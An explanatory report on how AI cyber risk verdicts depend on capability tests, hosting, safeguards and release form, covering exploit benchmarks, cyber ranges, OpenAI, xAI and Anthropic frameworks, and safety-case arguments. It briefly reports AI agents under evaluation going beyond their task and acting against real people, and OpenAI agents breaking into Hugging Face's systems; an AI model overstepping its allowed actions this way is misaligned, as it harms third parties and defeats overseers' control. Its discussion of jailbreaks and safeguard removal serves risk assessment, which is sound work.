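# How AI cyber risk verdicts depend on access, safeguards and form of release

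## How a cyber test becomes a risk verdict

When a developer finishes an advanced AI model, its staff, and sometimes a government institute, test how much the model could help someone break into computers. The conclusion they publish about that danger is a cyber risk verdict. A model that can build working exploits may still pose low cyber risk, because the verdict is a forecast that depends on the model's circumstances as well as on what it can do when nothing stops it. The model may run only on its developer's servers and refuse many requests, and staff may be able to close the accounts of people who misuse it. Attackers may also already have tools that are just as good. If those circumstances change, a verdict of "low risk" can become false even if the model's abilities stay the same.

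### Weights, access and safeguards

In practice, a language model is a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, which training adjusts until the model produces useful text. Anyone who has the file and enough computing power can run the model. Most leading companies keep the file to themselves and give customers access to a hosted model through an app or an API, a connection that lets one program send requests to another. Other developers publish the file. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes such open-weight models as ones whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify.

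Some forms of release fall between public access to a hosted model and open weights. A company can restrict a hosted model to vetted users, such as security teams. It can also let customers fine-tune a model on its servers, which means training the finished model further on their own examples. Fine-tuning can add skill and make the model less likely to refuse requests. With open weights, anyone can fine-tune the model without a host's permission.

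A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets an outsider make the software do something its makers did not intend. An exploit is the code or input that takes advantage of the flaw. Finding a vulnerability and building an exploit for it are separate skills, and a test may measure only one.

Model-level safeguards are refusals that the developer trains into the weights, so they are copied along with the weights. System-level safeguards are measures that the host runs on its servers, such as classifiers that scan requests and answers for signs of misuse, monitoring, identity checks and bans. As AISI points out, monitoring, classifiers and bans require control over access to the model, while people who have the weights can often reverse refusal training easily.

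Testers can switch these layers on and off. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) did so for its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), a report on a Chinese open-weight model. It measured the hacking ability of American comparison models with system-level safeguards disabled, then tested the safeguards on the versions available to the public. One report can therefore describe the same model under two sets of conditions. The versions with safeguards disabled still had their trained refusals, and CAISI tested no models with those refusals removed, so its capability scores may still somewhat understate what a model can do without any safeguards.

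### What the tests measure

AISI began tracking cyber abilities in 2023 by probing models in chat. It has since moved to harder tests, starting with capture-the-flag tasks, which are still widely used. In these tasks, the model has to find and exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden "flag". CAISI's CTF-Archive, for example, has 285 difficult challenges from a platform that Arizona State University developed, and a model's score is the share it completes. AISI sorts its own tasks by the experience a person would need, from a technical background with little security knowledge to ten or more years in the field.

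These tasks are easy to score and repeat. However, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* explains that even the hardest of them test specific skills in isolation, whereas a real attack chains dozens of steps across many machines. Similarly, *CyScenarioBench*, by the security company Irregular, reports that models often do well on single tasks but fail to put them in sequence or recover from their own errors. Irregular concludes that task-only tests underestimate operational risk. They could just as well overestimate it, since a model that passes every task but cannot combine them looks more dangerous than it is.

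*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tests one hard skill, turning a known vulnerability into a working exploit. It uses 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript and WebAssembly code in the Chrome browser. Google offers $10,000 to the first researcher who submits a working exploit for any one of them, which gives some sense of the difficulty. The model receives a short description of the flaw, the vulnerable source code and the patch that fixed it, so it does not have to discover the flaw itself. It then has 300 turns, each a round of thinking plus one use of a tool, to get as far as it can.

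The scoring follows the stages of an exploit. At the lowest stage, the model's code only reaches the faulty lines. Next it triggers the bug, usually causing a crash. It then gains controlled access to memory inside V8's sandbox, a barrier that confines the damage, and after that to memory outside it. At the highest stage, it runs code of the attacker's choosing. Lee and Brumley divide these stages into 16 flags, which a program checks against randomised challenges so that a model cannot pass by claiming success or pasting in a memorised answer.

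A percentage on this test includes partial progress, because CAISI reports the share of all available flags that a model captures. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the Chinese model Kimi K3 scored 32% without ever reaching the top level. Scores also depend on the set-up. When Lee and Brumley added automatic prompts that coached the model midway, GPT-5.5 reached the sandbox stage on 22 bugs, up from 13, while Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 16 to 8. They warn against reading the scores as a rate of real attacks, because they left out two steps a criminal would need: turning the exploit into a deployable payload, and making it work reliably on machines whose exact state is unknown. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has already achieved a perfect score, so the test has little room left to measure improvement among the strongest models.

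A cyber range tests whether a model can plan and carry out a whole attack by itself on a simulated network of machines, services and vulnerabilities. AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network with four subnets and about 20 hosts. The model must steal data from a protected internal database in 32 steps, which *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups into nine milestones. These steps include scouting the network, stealing credentials, moving from machine to machine and reverse-engineering unfamiliar software. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours.

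The Last Ones is realistic in length, but the opposition it presents is much less realistic. The model starts with a foothold inside the network, faces no active defenders or defensive software, and is not penalized for actions that would set off alarms. The designers also built in a path to the goal. So when Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, in April 2026, AISI concluded only that it could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had gained access to them. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network.

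Later ranges have closed part of that gap. On 1 December 2026, AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that two OpenAI models had solved a range with stronger security controls and no planted route, in every run they completed. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre soon responded by urging organisations to revisit their risk assessments, according to the headline of Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Both models ran with their cyber safeguards disabled, and AISI warned that the results do not reflect performance in public deployment.

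### Who issues verdicts

Developers judge their own models, usually in a system card, which accompanies a release and describes the tests and safeguards. They know the model best and can test any version of it, but they also have a product to sell.

Government institutes such as Britain's AISI provide a second opinion. AISI's American counterpart, part of the national standards agency NIST, began as the AI Safety Institute and then became CAISI, the name on its cyber reports from the summer of 2026. By October 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). American testing depends on developers' consent. The White House finalised a framework for testing models' hacking abilities in August 2026, but it is voluntary, according to Stanciuc's *US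 finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026).

Neither institute has worked without disruption. The American centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget, and by November it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after AI agents under evaluation went beyond their task in August and acted against real people. By 1 October it could resume most evaluation work, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

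The rest are outside evaluators: companies such as Irregular, research organisations such as RAND, and universities. The conclusions they can draw depend partly on what a developer lets them use. Lee and Brumley could include Mythos Preview, which was not open to the public, only because they had a collaboration agreement with Anthropic.

### From score to verdict

Testers make an assumption about access before they run any tests, when they choose which version of the model to examine. A score from a version with safeguards off applies to an attacker who has got past the host's defences, while a score from a version with all safeguards on applies to an ordinary customer who makes little effort to get around them. The choice of build also matters, because developers keep improving models under the same name. AISI reported that a later build of Mythos Preview solved The Last Ones in 6 of 10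 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for the build it had tested first.

Testers also set a budget. AISI stopped its runs on The Last Ones at 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write), and Mythos Preview was still making progress as it neared that limit. Anyone who bases a verdict on those runs assumes that attackers would also stop at about 100 million tokens.

Evaluators may then combine the scores. CAISI uses a method from educational testing that gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The chance that the model solves the task is σ(θ − δ), where σ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1 and gives 50% when ability equals difficulty. On CAISI's published scale, 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten, which would raise a model's chance of solving a task from 50% to about 91%. This places models on a single scale, but the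 result can be no better than the tests behind it. For Kimi K3, UK AISI and CAISI could base their estimate only on ExploitBench, because the model's hosting arrangements limited which tests they could run, and they gave that estimate a wider margin of error.

Developers assign a risk category by comparing test results with a threshold. The highest level in OpenAI's safety framework is Critical, one step above High. It covers, among other things, a model that can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build exploits for them unaided. No benchmark reproduces "many" such systems, so someone has to judge whether the available results come close enough. In August 2026 OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out the Critical level for the forthcoming Astra, a statement that reflected both the model's results and what the tests could not exclude. By September OpenAI had classified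 the model as Critical, and SecurityWeek reported that the classification required extra safeguards before release.

Those safeguards also depend on how people access the model. For Astra, OpenAI strengthened the trained refusals, set stricter limits for accounts it considers higher-risk and gave its monitoring of high-risk users more context. A verdict that counts these measures in the model's favour depends on a host running the model, since a downloaded copy has no accounts to restrict. It also depends on the host being able to tell which users are dangerous, and on few of those users finding a jailbreak, an input that gets the model to give help its safeguards should block.

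An outside evaluator can reach a verdict without taking that last step. Irregular concluded in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that offensive use of the model could pose "meaningful risk to real-world systems", though it saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. It based this conclusion on the model's record of finding and exploiting serious vulnerabilities.

### Three questions under one word

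"Risk" in a verdict can mean three things. The first is capability, which is what the model can do with good prompts and tools and nothing stopping it. Capture-the-flag tasks, ExploitBench and cyber ranges are meant to measure this. The second is marginal risk, which is what a release adds to what attackers could already do. A very capable model adds little if attackers can already download an equally capable one for free. The third is operational risk, which is the harm to expect from real attackers with the access they will actually have. It depends on their skill and motives, on how well their targets defend themselves, and on residual risk, the danger that remains after safeguards are taken into account.

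Two RAND experiments show how far apart the answers can be. The first gave people capture-the-flag challenges and the chatbots of August 2025 to measure uplift, the help a model gives beyond what a person already knows. The uplift was statistically insignificant, and participants almost never solved the harder challenges, even with eight hours. The second, reported in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an agent that can run commands itself. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, from simple prompts that contained no meaningful security knowledge.

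In the second experiment, the models were newer and the human did little of the work, so the comparison cannot show how much each change contributed. It does show that models can do better as agents than weak results from people using a chatbot would suggest. Capture-the-flag tasks also differ from real break-ins because they have no defenders, and Sperisen and colleagues note that AI may be helping defenders too.

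## Whether a verdict rates ability or remaining risk

On 1 September 2026 OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical in cybersecurity, and two days later it released the model to the public. The two decisions are compatible only because "Critical" rates what Astra can do, not the risk that remains with its safeguards in place. OpenAI announced the rating together with a separate judgement that those safeguards reduced the risk enough for release.

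xAI, the company behind the Grok models, has used its verdict words differently. When it wrote in 2025 that Grok 4 Fast presented "a low risk", it had already counted the model's safeguards. OpenAI's "High" and xAI's "low" therefore do not belong on the same scale, and both words could be true of the same model.

### OpenAI's thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two cyber thresholds, High and Critical, without mentioning refusals, monitoring or who can use the model. A model reaches High if it removes bottlenecks that now limit the scale of cyber operations, either by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. A model reaches Critical if it can build exploits for many well-defended systems unaided, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack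 on hardened targets when given only a broad goal.

To find out whether a model has crossed a threshold, OpenAI tries to measure the most a determined attacker could get out of it. Testers use a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds, with the most capable settings and the best available scaffolds (software that gives a model tools and organises its work). OpenAI treats the results as a lower bound because better scaffolds may later bring out more skill.

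After testing, staff put the results into a Capabilities Report and describe the safeguards in a separate Safeguards Report, an arrangement that OpenAI says parallels Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, reads both. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group then assesses residual risk and advises the leadership on whether the model is safe enough to deploy.

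OpenAI gives a model that crosses a threshold two verdicts, a capability level and a finding on whether its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The capability level determines when the safeguards must be ready. A model rated High needs them before release, while one rated Critical also needs them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

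The form of release can affect verdicts on both ability and remaining risk. OpenAI wants its testers to match their methods to the access attackers will have, so they should fine-tune a model before rating it if the company plans to publish the weights. A capability rating made for a hosted release may therefore be too low for an open release of the same model. OpenAI also calls for a new assessment if a change such as publishing the weights or offering fine-tuning means that the old reports no longer reasonably apply.

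The names of the levels can be confusing, partly because OpenAI used to apply them to risk. The earlier version of its Preparedness Framework referred to "critical" pre-mitigation risk, as quoted in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on the site AI Lab Watch. In 2025 OpenAI defined High and Critical as capability thresholds and dropped "low" and "medium", which it said had played no part in how it ran the framework. A model below High now gets no grade, which does not mean that OpenAI found its risk to be low. OpenAI still mixes the terms "capability" and "risk". Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes three models as having "High capability in both Cybersecurity and Biological and Chemical risk".

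### The first models treated as High

In December 2025 OpenAI said it was planning as though each new model could reach "high" levels of cybersecurity capability. It cited a capture-the-flag test on which GPT-5 scored 27% in August and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. Axios' headline, *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), presented this statement about capability as a forecast of risk.

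OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, with GPT-5.3-Codex, and GPT-5.4 followed. "Treated as High" is a weaker claim than "has reached High". OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains that the company has sometimes treated models as having crossed a threshold without direct evidence that they had, because it could not rule this out. A High rating can therefore reflect caution about a model's capability as well as a measurement of it.

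OpenAI would have reason to lower such a rating if stronger tests showed that the model fell short of the threshold, and to raise it if the model proved to meet the Critical definition. Better safeguards or a newly discovered jailbreak would not change the rating. A jailbreak bears on the other verdict, about whether the safeguards are good enough.

The High label also helps determine which safeguards a model gets. OpenAI added two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, to the Astra family in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it treated both as High and therefore gave them the same safeguards as their GPT-5.6 predecessors.

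### Astra, from "cannot rule out" to Critical

In its "cannot rule out" statement about Astra, OpenAI rated capability alone. It published the statement on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), after only a few days of internal tests. More testing could have confirmed the capability or ruled it out.

Because of the statement, OpenAI tightened the protection of Astra's weights, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and paused internal work that did not meet the new security requirements, although no customer could use Astra yet. A verdict that rated only the danger from public users would have given the company little reason to do any of this. But an unreleased model can also cause harm. That summer, OpenAI agents running a cyber evaluation had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not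 involved, and OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the incident.

By 1 September OpenAI had enough evidence to assign the Critical rating. Some of it came from experiments in which Astra attacked widely used, hardened software. Experts supervised the model but gave it no ideas or directions. OpenAI reports in the system card that Astra took 29 hours to find unknown flaws in a browser and combine them into a working attack. The experts then found that the browser build it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the official release, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to that release. Astra also found a way to gain higher privileges in a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

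In Irregular's tests, reported in the same system card, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it solved none of the seven hardest and beat no fully hardened target. These results can be consistent with OpenAI's, because the targets were different and "hardened" covers a wide range of defences. Still, one browser and one operating system are a small sample of the "many" systems the threshold refers to. Evidence that Astra's successes do not carry over to other targets would count against the Critical rating, but a higher refusal rate would not.

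Astra's other verdict, that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, applies to the model as OpenAI hosts it. In OpenAI's tests under default access, Astra completed 2.4% of requests for proof-of-concept exploits, which show that a flaw can be exploited. With Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's programme for approved defenders, it completed 92%. OpenAI designed this test to check whether safeguards obstruct useful security work, so the percentages are not success rates for attacks. But they show that the same model can be almost useless for a task or very good at it, depending on the user's access. The exploit-building scores that OpenAI published with the Critical rating also came from Daybreak Blue rather than default access.

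OpenAI would have to reconsider this second verdict if someone found a jailbreak that worked across many requests, or if criminals took over approved users' accounts. Its threat model includes both. Publishing the weights would undermine the verdict more completely.

Even while it holds, the verdict covers less than its wording may suggest. OpenAI's cyber scenarios were catastrophes: a self-spreading exploit in widely used systems, disruption of critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into international finance that costs billions. OpenAI says its safeguards also address many lesser harms. But a finding that the safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm does not establish that Astra is of little use for, say, extorting a small company.

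Outsiders also have trouble checking the finding. The AI Lab Watch critique calls OpenAI's standard for High safeguards "super vague" and objects that sufficiently minimizing the risk would be the right aim at any dangerous level of capability. The April 2025 framework had no standard for Critical models and required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified one. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI promised to develop the framework further. The Astra system card describes many safeguards and tests, but it summarises an internal report whose details OpenAI withholds, partly because they could help attackers. That is a good reason for secrecy, but it means the public has to rely on OpenAI's judgement of its own defences.

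A short news item can easily blur the distinction between the two verdicts. OpenAI had determined that a model had critical capability and had judged the risk acceptable for release, but Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI had determined the model to be a "critical" cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, still covers capabilities and safeguards in separate chapters.

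### Two verdicts on Grok

xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) has a single summary verdict: "With these mitigations", xAI believes, the model presents a low risk "for malicious use and loss of control". This is a verdict on residual risk. It is also broader than a cyber verdict, since malicious use includes everything from hacking to biological weapons. Anyone who quotes it as a finding about cyberattack alone gives it more precision than it has.

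In the same card, xAI reports that Grok 4 Fast, with safeguards removed, solved 30% of the challenges in CyBench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag tasks, without hints about the intermediate steps. xAI notes that a high score on its tests of dangerous skills shows greater capability, "not necessarily increased risk". That is reasonable, but it means that its "low risk" verdict depends heavily on the safeguards.

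Those safeguards were fairly limited for hacking. xAI had trained the model to refuse harmful requests and added a system prompt, which is a set of instructions placed before every conversation. It found that including its refusal policy in this prompt greatly reduced harmful answers. The company also filtered incoming requests, but the subjects it lists for filtering are biological and chemical weapons, self-harm and child sexual abuse material, not cyberattacks. In xAI's tests, the model answered almost no harmful requests in chat, but it complied with 8% of those in AgentHarm, a test of malicious tasks that require several actions.

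A change in who controls the system prompt could therefore change the verdict, even if the CyBench score stayed at 30%. Someone running the model on their own computers could leave out the instructions, as could a host that decided they were too restrictive. A jailbreak that worked reliably for hacking requests would also undermine the claim of low risk.

By April 2026 xAI had changed its wording. Its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) gives the overall verdict that the model, "with safeguards", does not pose significantly more risk than earlier generations. This still rates residual risk, but relative to earlier models. A series of such verdicts could conceal a large increase in risk if each new model is slightly riskier than the last.

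xAI reasons differently in the card's separate cyber verdict, inferring marginal risk from capability without using the safeguards as a premise. Grok 4.20 solved 53% of CyBench before safeguards, up from 43% for Grok 4. xAI concluded that the model "does not exceed the current frontier of capabilities" and so does not substantially increase cybersecurity risk. The company says it assessed the model under its Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework, but the cyber section judges the model only against what other models can do.

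The verdict would change if Grok moved ahead of its competitors, but not necessarily if they all improved together. The comparison also leaves out how easily people can misuse each model. If two models have the same CyBench score but one refuses nearly all hacking requests and the other refuses few, the second could add considerable risk without being more capable than the leading models. Grok 4.20 raises this concern because it complied with 30% of the malicious tasks on AgentHarm without any jailbreak. That looks much worse than Grok 4 Fast's 8%, although xAI may not have run or graded the two tests in the same way. xAI said it would continue to explore further measures such as real-time safety monitoring.

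### Release form under the European code

OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework partly to meet a Californian law and partly to meet the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which sets out how developers can comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI (2026) describes its older Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach. The new document applies relevant parts of that framework to these legal requirements.

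OpenAI's three "risk tiers" for cyber offence describe capability, despite their name. Tier 3 repeats the definition of Critical capability almost word for word. Tier 2 resembles High capability but adds that the model gives substantial help to small organisations. OpenAI then decides whether to accept a model's residual risk by considering the scale and probability of harm and whether the safeguards are sufficient.

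In the document, OpenAI commits to considering a model's "release and distribution strategy" when it chooses safeguards. It also commits to documenting why it considers the risk acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification "may no longer hold". For a hosted model, publishing the weights would be an obvious condition to include. Readers could use such a record to tell when a residual-risk verdict no longer applies, but OpenAI commits only to documenting the conditions, not to publishing them.

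The governance framework also sets a lower threshold for serious harm than the Preparedness Framework. It covers a model's contribution to a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The same safeguards, for the same model and users, could therefore be sufficient under one framework and insufficient under the other.

### Which should come first

The best argument for rating capability first is that the rating remains useful when the form of release changes. If OpenAI published Astra's weights, the Critical rating would still apply, but the finding about safeguards would lose much of its basis. A developer can also act on a capability rating before any customer has access, as Astra's case shows.

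But a capability rating can become too low, because fine-tuning can give a model skills it did not show in the original tests, and better scaffolds can make an old model more effective. It is safest to treat the rating as a minimum for what the model can do. That minimum is enough to rule out some claims of safety, but a model that scored below a threshold while hosted may cross it after release.

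Ranking models by capability alone can also direct attention to the wrong one. A model rated Critical but kept behind strong safeguards may put the public in less danger than a model with the lower rating of High that anyone can download and alter. The capability rating should be used to decide how much protection a model needs, and the expected harm should be estimated separately.

The case for rating residual risk is strongest when a verdict is meant for the public. People suffer from attacks that actually happen, so the verdict ought to reflect what attackers can get from the model and distinguish between two companies whose models are equally capable but whose safeguards are not. If safeguards made no difference to the verdict, developers would get no credit for building them. Release decisions have to rest on residual risk in any case, and OpenAI's do, even though its best-known labels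 rate capability.

The main objection to rating remaining risk is that it is harder to measure than ability. Testers can repeat a capability test, but a verdict on safeguards is a prediction about attackers who adapt, and a single new jailbreak may overturn it. Outside testing can reduce the problem of developers judging their own safeguards, provided the testers examine the version and form of access that the public will have.

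These objections are a reason to publish the capability result and the conditions next to the residual-risk verdict, not to drop the verdict. Of the two possible misreadings, taking "low risk" as a measure of capability is the more harmful. A reader who does so may see no need to test the model again before its weights are published, and by the time the mistake is discovered, other people will have copies. A reader who takes "Critical" as a measure of remaining risk will worry too much about a well-guarded model.

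## The conditions inside a claim of low cyber risk

In September 2026 Anthropic released two forms of one model, with identical weights. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5.1, but only vetted users have direct access to Claude Mythos 5.1. With safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 built a full exploit in 245 of 250 attempts on known Firefox crashes, in a test without the browser's sandbox. Yet according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Fable 5.1 gives no more help with cyber tasks than Claude Opus 4.8, an older model.

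The difference comes from the safeguards. Anthropic's classifiers flagged the work in all of the company's cyber evaluations, and on most interfaces a flagged request goes to Opus 4.8 instead. Attackers there get only the older model's help, if the classifiers flag their requests too. Anthropic considers its safeguards extremely difficult to jailbreak, though not impossible. If someone stole the weights, the conclusion about Fable would no longer apply, and the 245 exploits would be a better guide to the danger.

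### Six premises

An argument for low cyber risk can have up to six premises. They concern what the model can do, who can access it, which requests it refuses, whether the host detects and stops misuse in time, whether the weights stay private, and how long these conditions will last.

Nobody can test a model on every possible attack, so evidence about what it can do is always indirect. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) shows how a developer could reason from a limited set of tests. The developer starts with the least demanding ways the model could do harm, such as helping a technical person with no security training to attack critical infrastructure as well as a junior specialist could. It then picks capture-the-flag tasks that resemble this work and measures how people at each level perform on them. If the model cannot raise the beginner to the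 junior specialist's level, it probably cannot give more advanced help either. This reasoning fails if the tasks are a poor substitute for real attacks, or if the testers did not bring out the model's full ability.

A verdict of low cyber risk may cover only low-skilled attackers, even if more skilled ones also have access to the model. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from an industry body of AI developers, found that companies' frameworks focus on low-skilled attackers and generally set no thresholds for what highly skilled, well-funded groups could do with a model.

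A refusal rate measures the share of requests a model refuses, which can differ from the share of attacks that refusals prevent. In its cyber jailbreak tests, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but an attack may involve many requests, and the attacker may need answers to only some of them. To estimate risk, a developer needs to know how many attackers fail or give up because of refusals, which depends on their patience as well as on the model.

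Monitoring helps only if someone acts on it before the damage is done. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that strengthens its safeguards or restricts access within a month of learning that risk is rising. In one of the paper's simulations, a jailbreak makes the model as helpful as it would be without safeguards. The risk takes three months to pass the acceptable limit, so a one-month response is fast enough. These figures are illustrative, and the simulated attackers need weeks of help to do serious harm. If they needed only a few days of help, a month would be too slow. A host may also hesitate to act, because developers have strong incentives not to shut down a model or withdraw it from the market, as Goemans and colleagues point out.

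Refusals and monitoring protect people only from attackers who use the hosted copy, not from someone who steals the weights. A theft would have much the same effect as publishing the weights, except that at first only the thief would benefit. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists stricter isolation and encryption of saved versions among the steps it took to secure Astra.

All of these premises can become false after a verdict is published. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to state the assumptions in their threat models and update them as attackers change their methods. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends new tests whenever a model's training, tools or form of release changes materially. Even if a host's safeguards keep working, they may not protect the public for long. AISI found in mid-2026 that leading open-weight models had about the same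 cyber abilities as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. If the gap stays that small, attackers will soon be able to get similar help from a model with no host.

### Two arguments for low risk

Goemans and colleagues distinguish two ways a developer can use these premises to argue for low risk. In an inability argument, the developer claims that the model cannot do something dangerous "even absent any safeguards". In a control argument, the developer claims that the model could do it without safeguards but cannot "given existing safeguards".

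An inability argument depends on only two of the six premises, those about what the model can do and how long that will remain true. If the model cannot help enough, it does not matter who has it or whether it refuses. Inability is therefore the natural argument for publishing weights, and OpenAI used it in 2025 for its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. Its staff fine-tuned the model for cyberattack, as a determined criminal might, using OpenAI's own advanced training tools. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the model still fell short of the High threshold. Fine-tuning was essential to the test because OpenAI could not revoke access or add safeguards after release.

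A control argument can start from a much more capable model, but it depends on the premises about access, refusals, monitoring and the privacy of the weights. Clymer and colleagues treat safeguards as a delay. Suppose an attacker needs answers to 20 requests and could get two a day from an unprotected model, so the work would take ten days. If getting past the safeguards takes another 30 days, the attacker reaches the same chance of success only on day 40. The developer then estimates how many attackers would keep trying for that long. Clymer and colleagues assume, among other things, that the number of attempts per year is fixed and that each attempt is independent of the others. They acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false, but argue that developers can compensate by choosing cautious values.

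Some of the safeguards can make up for each other's failures. For example, monitoring may catch an attacker whose requests the model should have refused. But if the weights get out, access limits, monitoring and bans all fail, and refusals become much easier to remove. The privacy of the weights is therefore the most important premise in a control argument.

Anthropic's system card contains both kinds of argument. Under the company's compliance framework, Mythos 5.1 falls in the lower of two cyber risk tiers because Anthropic has not seen it develop new kinds of attack, even with safeguards off. This inability argument applies only to the upper tier. Fable 5.1 has the same weights, but the claim that it adds nothing to Opus 4.8 is a control argument. Quoting only the tier or only the comparison with Opus 4.8 would mislead readers about how much the safeguards matter.

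*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that developers would rely on inability arguments at first and need other arguments once their models crossed dangerous thresholds. OpenAI had to make this change in February 2026, when it first treated a model as High in cybersecurity. For such models, it argues that its safeguards reduce the risk enough. As models improve, verdicts of low risk will depend on more premises, and more of them will be about what the host must keep doing.

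### Which premises survive

A jailbreak, fine-tuning access and published weights each affect different premises. In the table, "jailbreak" means one that reliably gets a hosted model to comply with hacking requests.

| Premise | Argument that needs it | After a jailbreak | With fine-tuning access | With published weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model cannot help enough to matter | Inability | Survives if testers measured ability without refusals | Needs a new test, because training may add skill | Survives only if tests included fine-tuning and good tools |
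| Only certain people can reach the model | Control | Survives | Survives | Fails |
| The model refuses harmful requests | Control | Fails for the requests the jailbreak covers | May fail, because training can weaken refusals | Fails against anyone willing to remove them |
| The host sees and stops misuse in time | Control | May survive if monitoring works separately from refusals | May survive if the host also monitors the altered models | Fails |
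| The weights stay private | Control | Survives | Survives | Fails |
| The other premises will last | Both | Depends on how fast the host responds | Needs checking as customers alter the model | Control has already failed; inability must hold against later tools too |

A finding that a model can't perform a cyber task depends heavily on how the testers worked. If they used a model that still refused some requests, they may have mistaken refusal for inability, and a jailbreak could reveal the mistake. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls for testers to try foreseeable enhancements, including fine-tuning. It describes this as important for closed models that customers can fine-tune, and especially important for models whose weights the developer plans to publish.

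An inability argument also has to hold for longer when the weights are public. A host can withdraw its model if attackers learn to get more out of it, but Goemans and colleagues note that a developer cannot effectively take an open model offline, because people can copy and redistribute it. The developer therefore has to allow for attacks nobody has yet tried, and for attackers, such as governments, who may have better training data than the testers did.

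### A simple formula

A short formula shows how the premises combine:

expected successes = attempts × share that get help × share not cut off × success rate when helped

"Attempts" are the attacks that people try to carry out with the model's help in, say, a year. Access and refusals determine what share of them get help, and monitoring and bans determine what share of those continue without interruption. The success rate among the remaining attempts depends on the model's ability, the attacker's skill and the target's defences. The privacy of the weights is not a separate factor, but if the weights are not private, the host can do little to keep the share that gets help or the share that continues below 100%.

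All the numbers in the following table are invented.

| Model and release form | Attempts | Get help | Not cut off | Succeed when helped | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capable model, hosted | 1,000 | 5% | 50% | 10% | 2.5 |
| Capable model, open weights | 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 10% | 100 |
| Weak model, hosted | 1,000 | 5% | 50% | 0.1% | 0.025 |
| Weak model, open weights | 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 0.1% | 1 |

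With the capable hosted model, 50 attempts get help, the host stops 25 of them, and an average of 2.5 of the rest succeed. Publishing the weights leaves the model's capability unchanged but multiplies the average number of successes by 40, to 100, because 20 times as many attempts get help and the host no longer stops half of them.

For the weak model the ratio is also 40, since the success rate changes by the same factor in both rows. But with open weights the weak model leads to only about one success a year, fewer than the capable model does behind all its safeguards. A model's lack of capability can therefore make its release safe even though publishing the weights multiplies the risk. However, this only lowers the chance that each attempt succeeds. If the weak open model made attacks so easy to launch that people tried 100,000 of them, it too would produce 100 successes.

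The formula also covers intermediate cases. If a jailbreak let 80% of attempts get help from the capable hosted model and the host still cut off half, there would be 40 successes. If customers could fine-tune the model, and this raised the share of attempts that get help to 20% and the success rate to 15%, there would be 15 successes. Any of these outcomes could follow the same score on a capability test.

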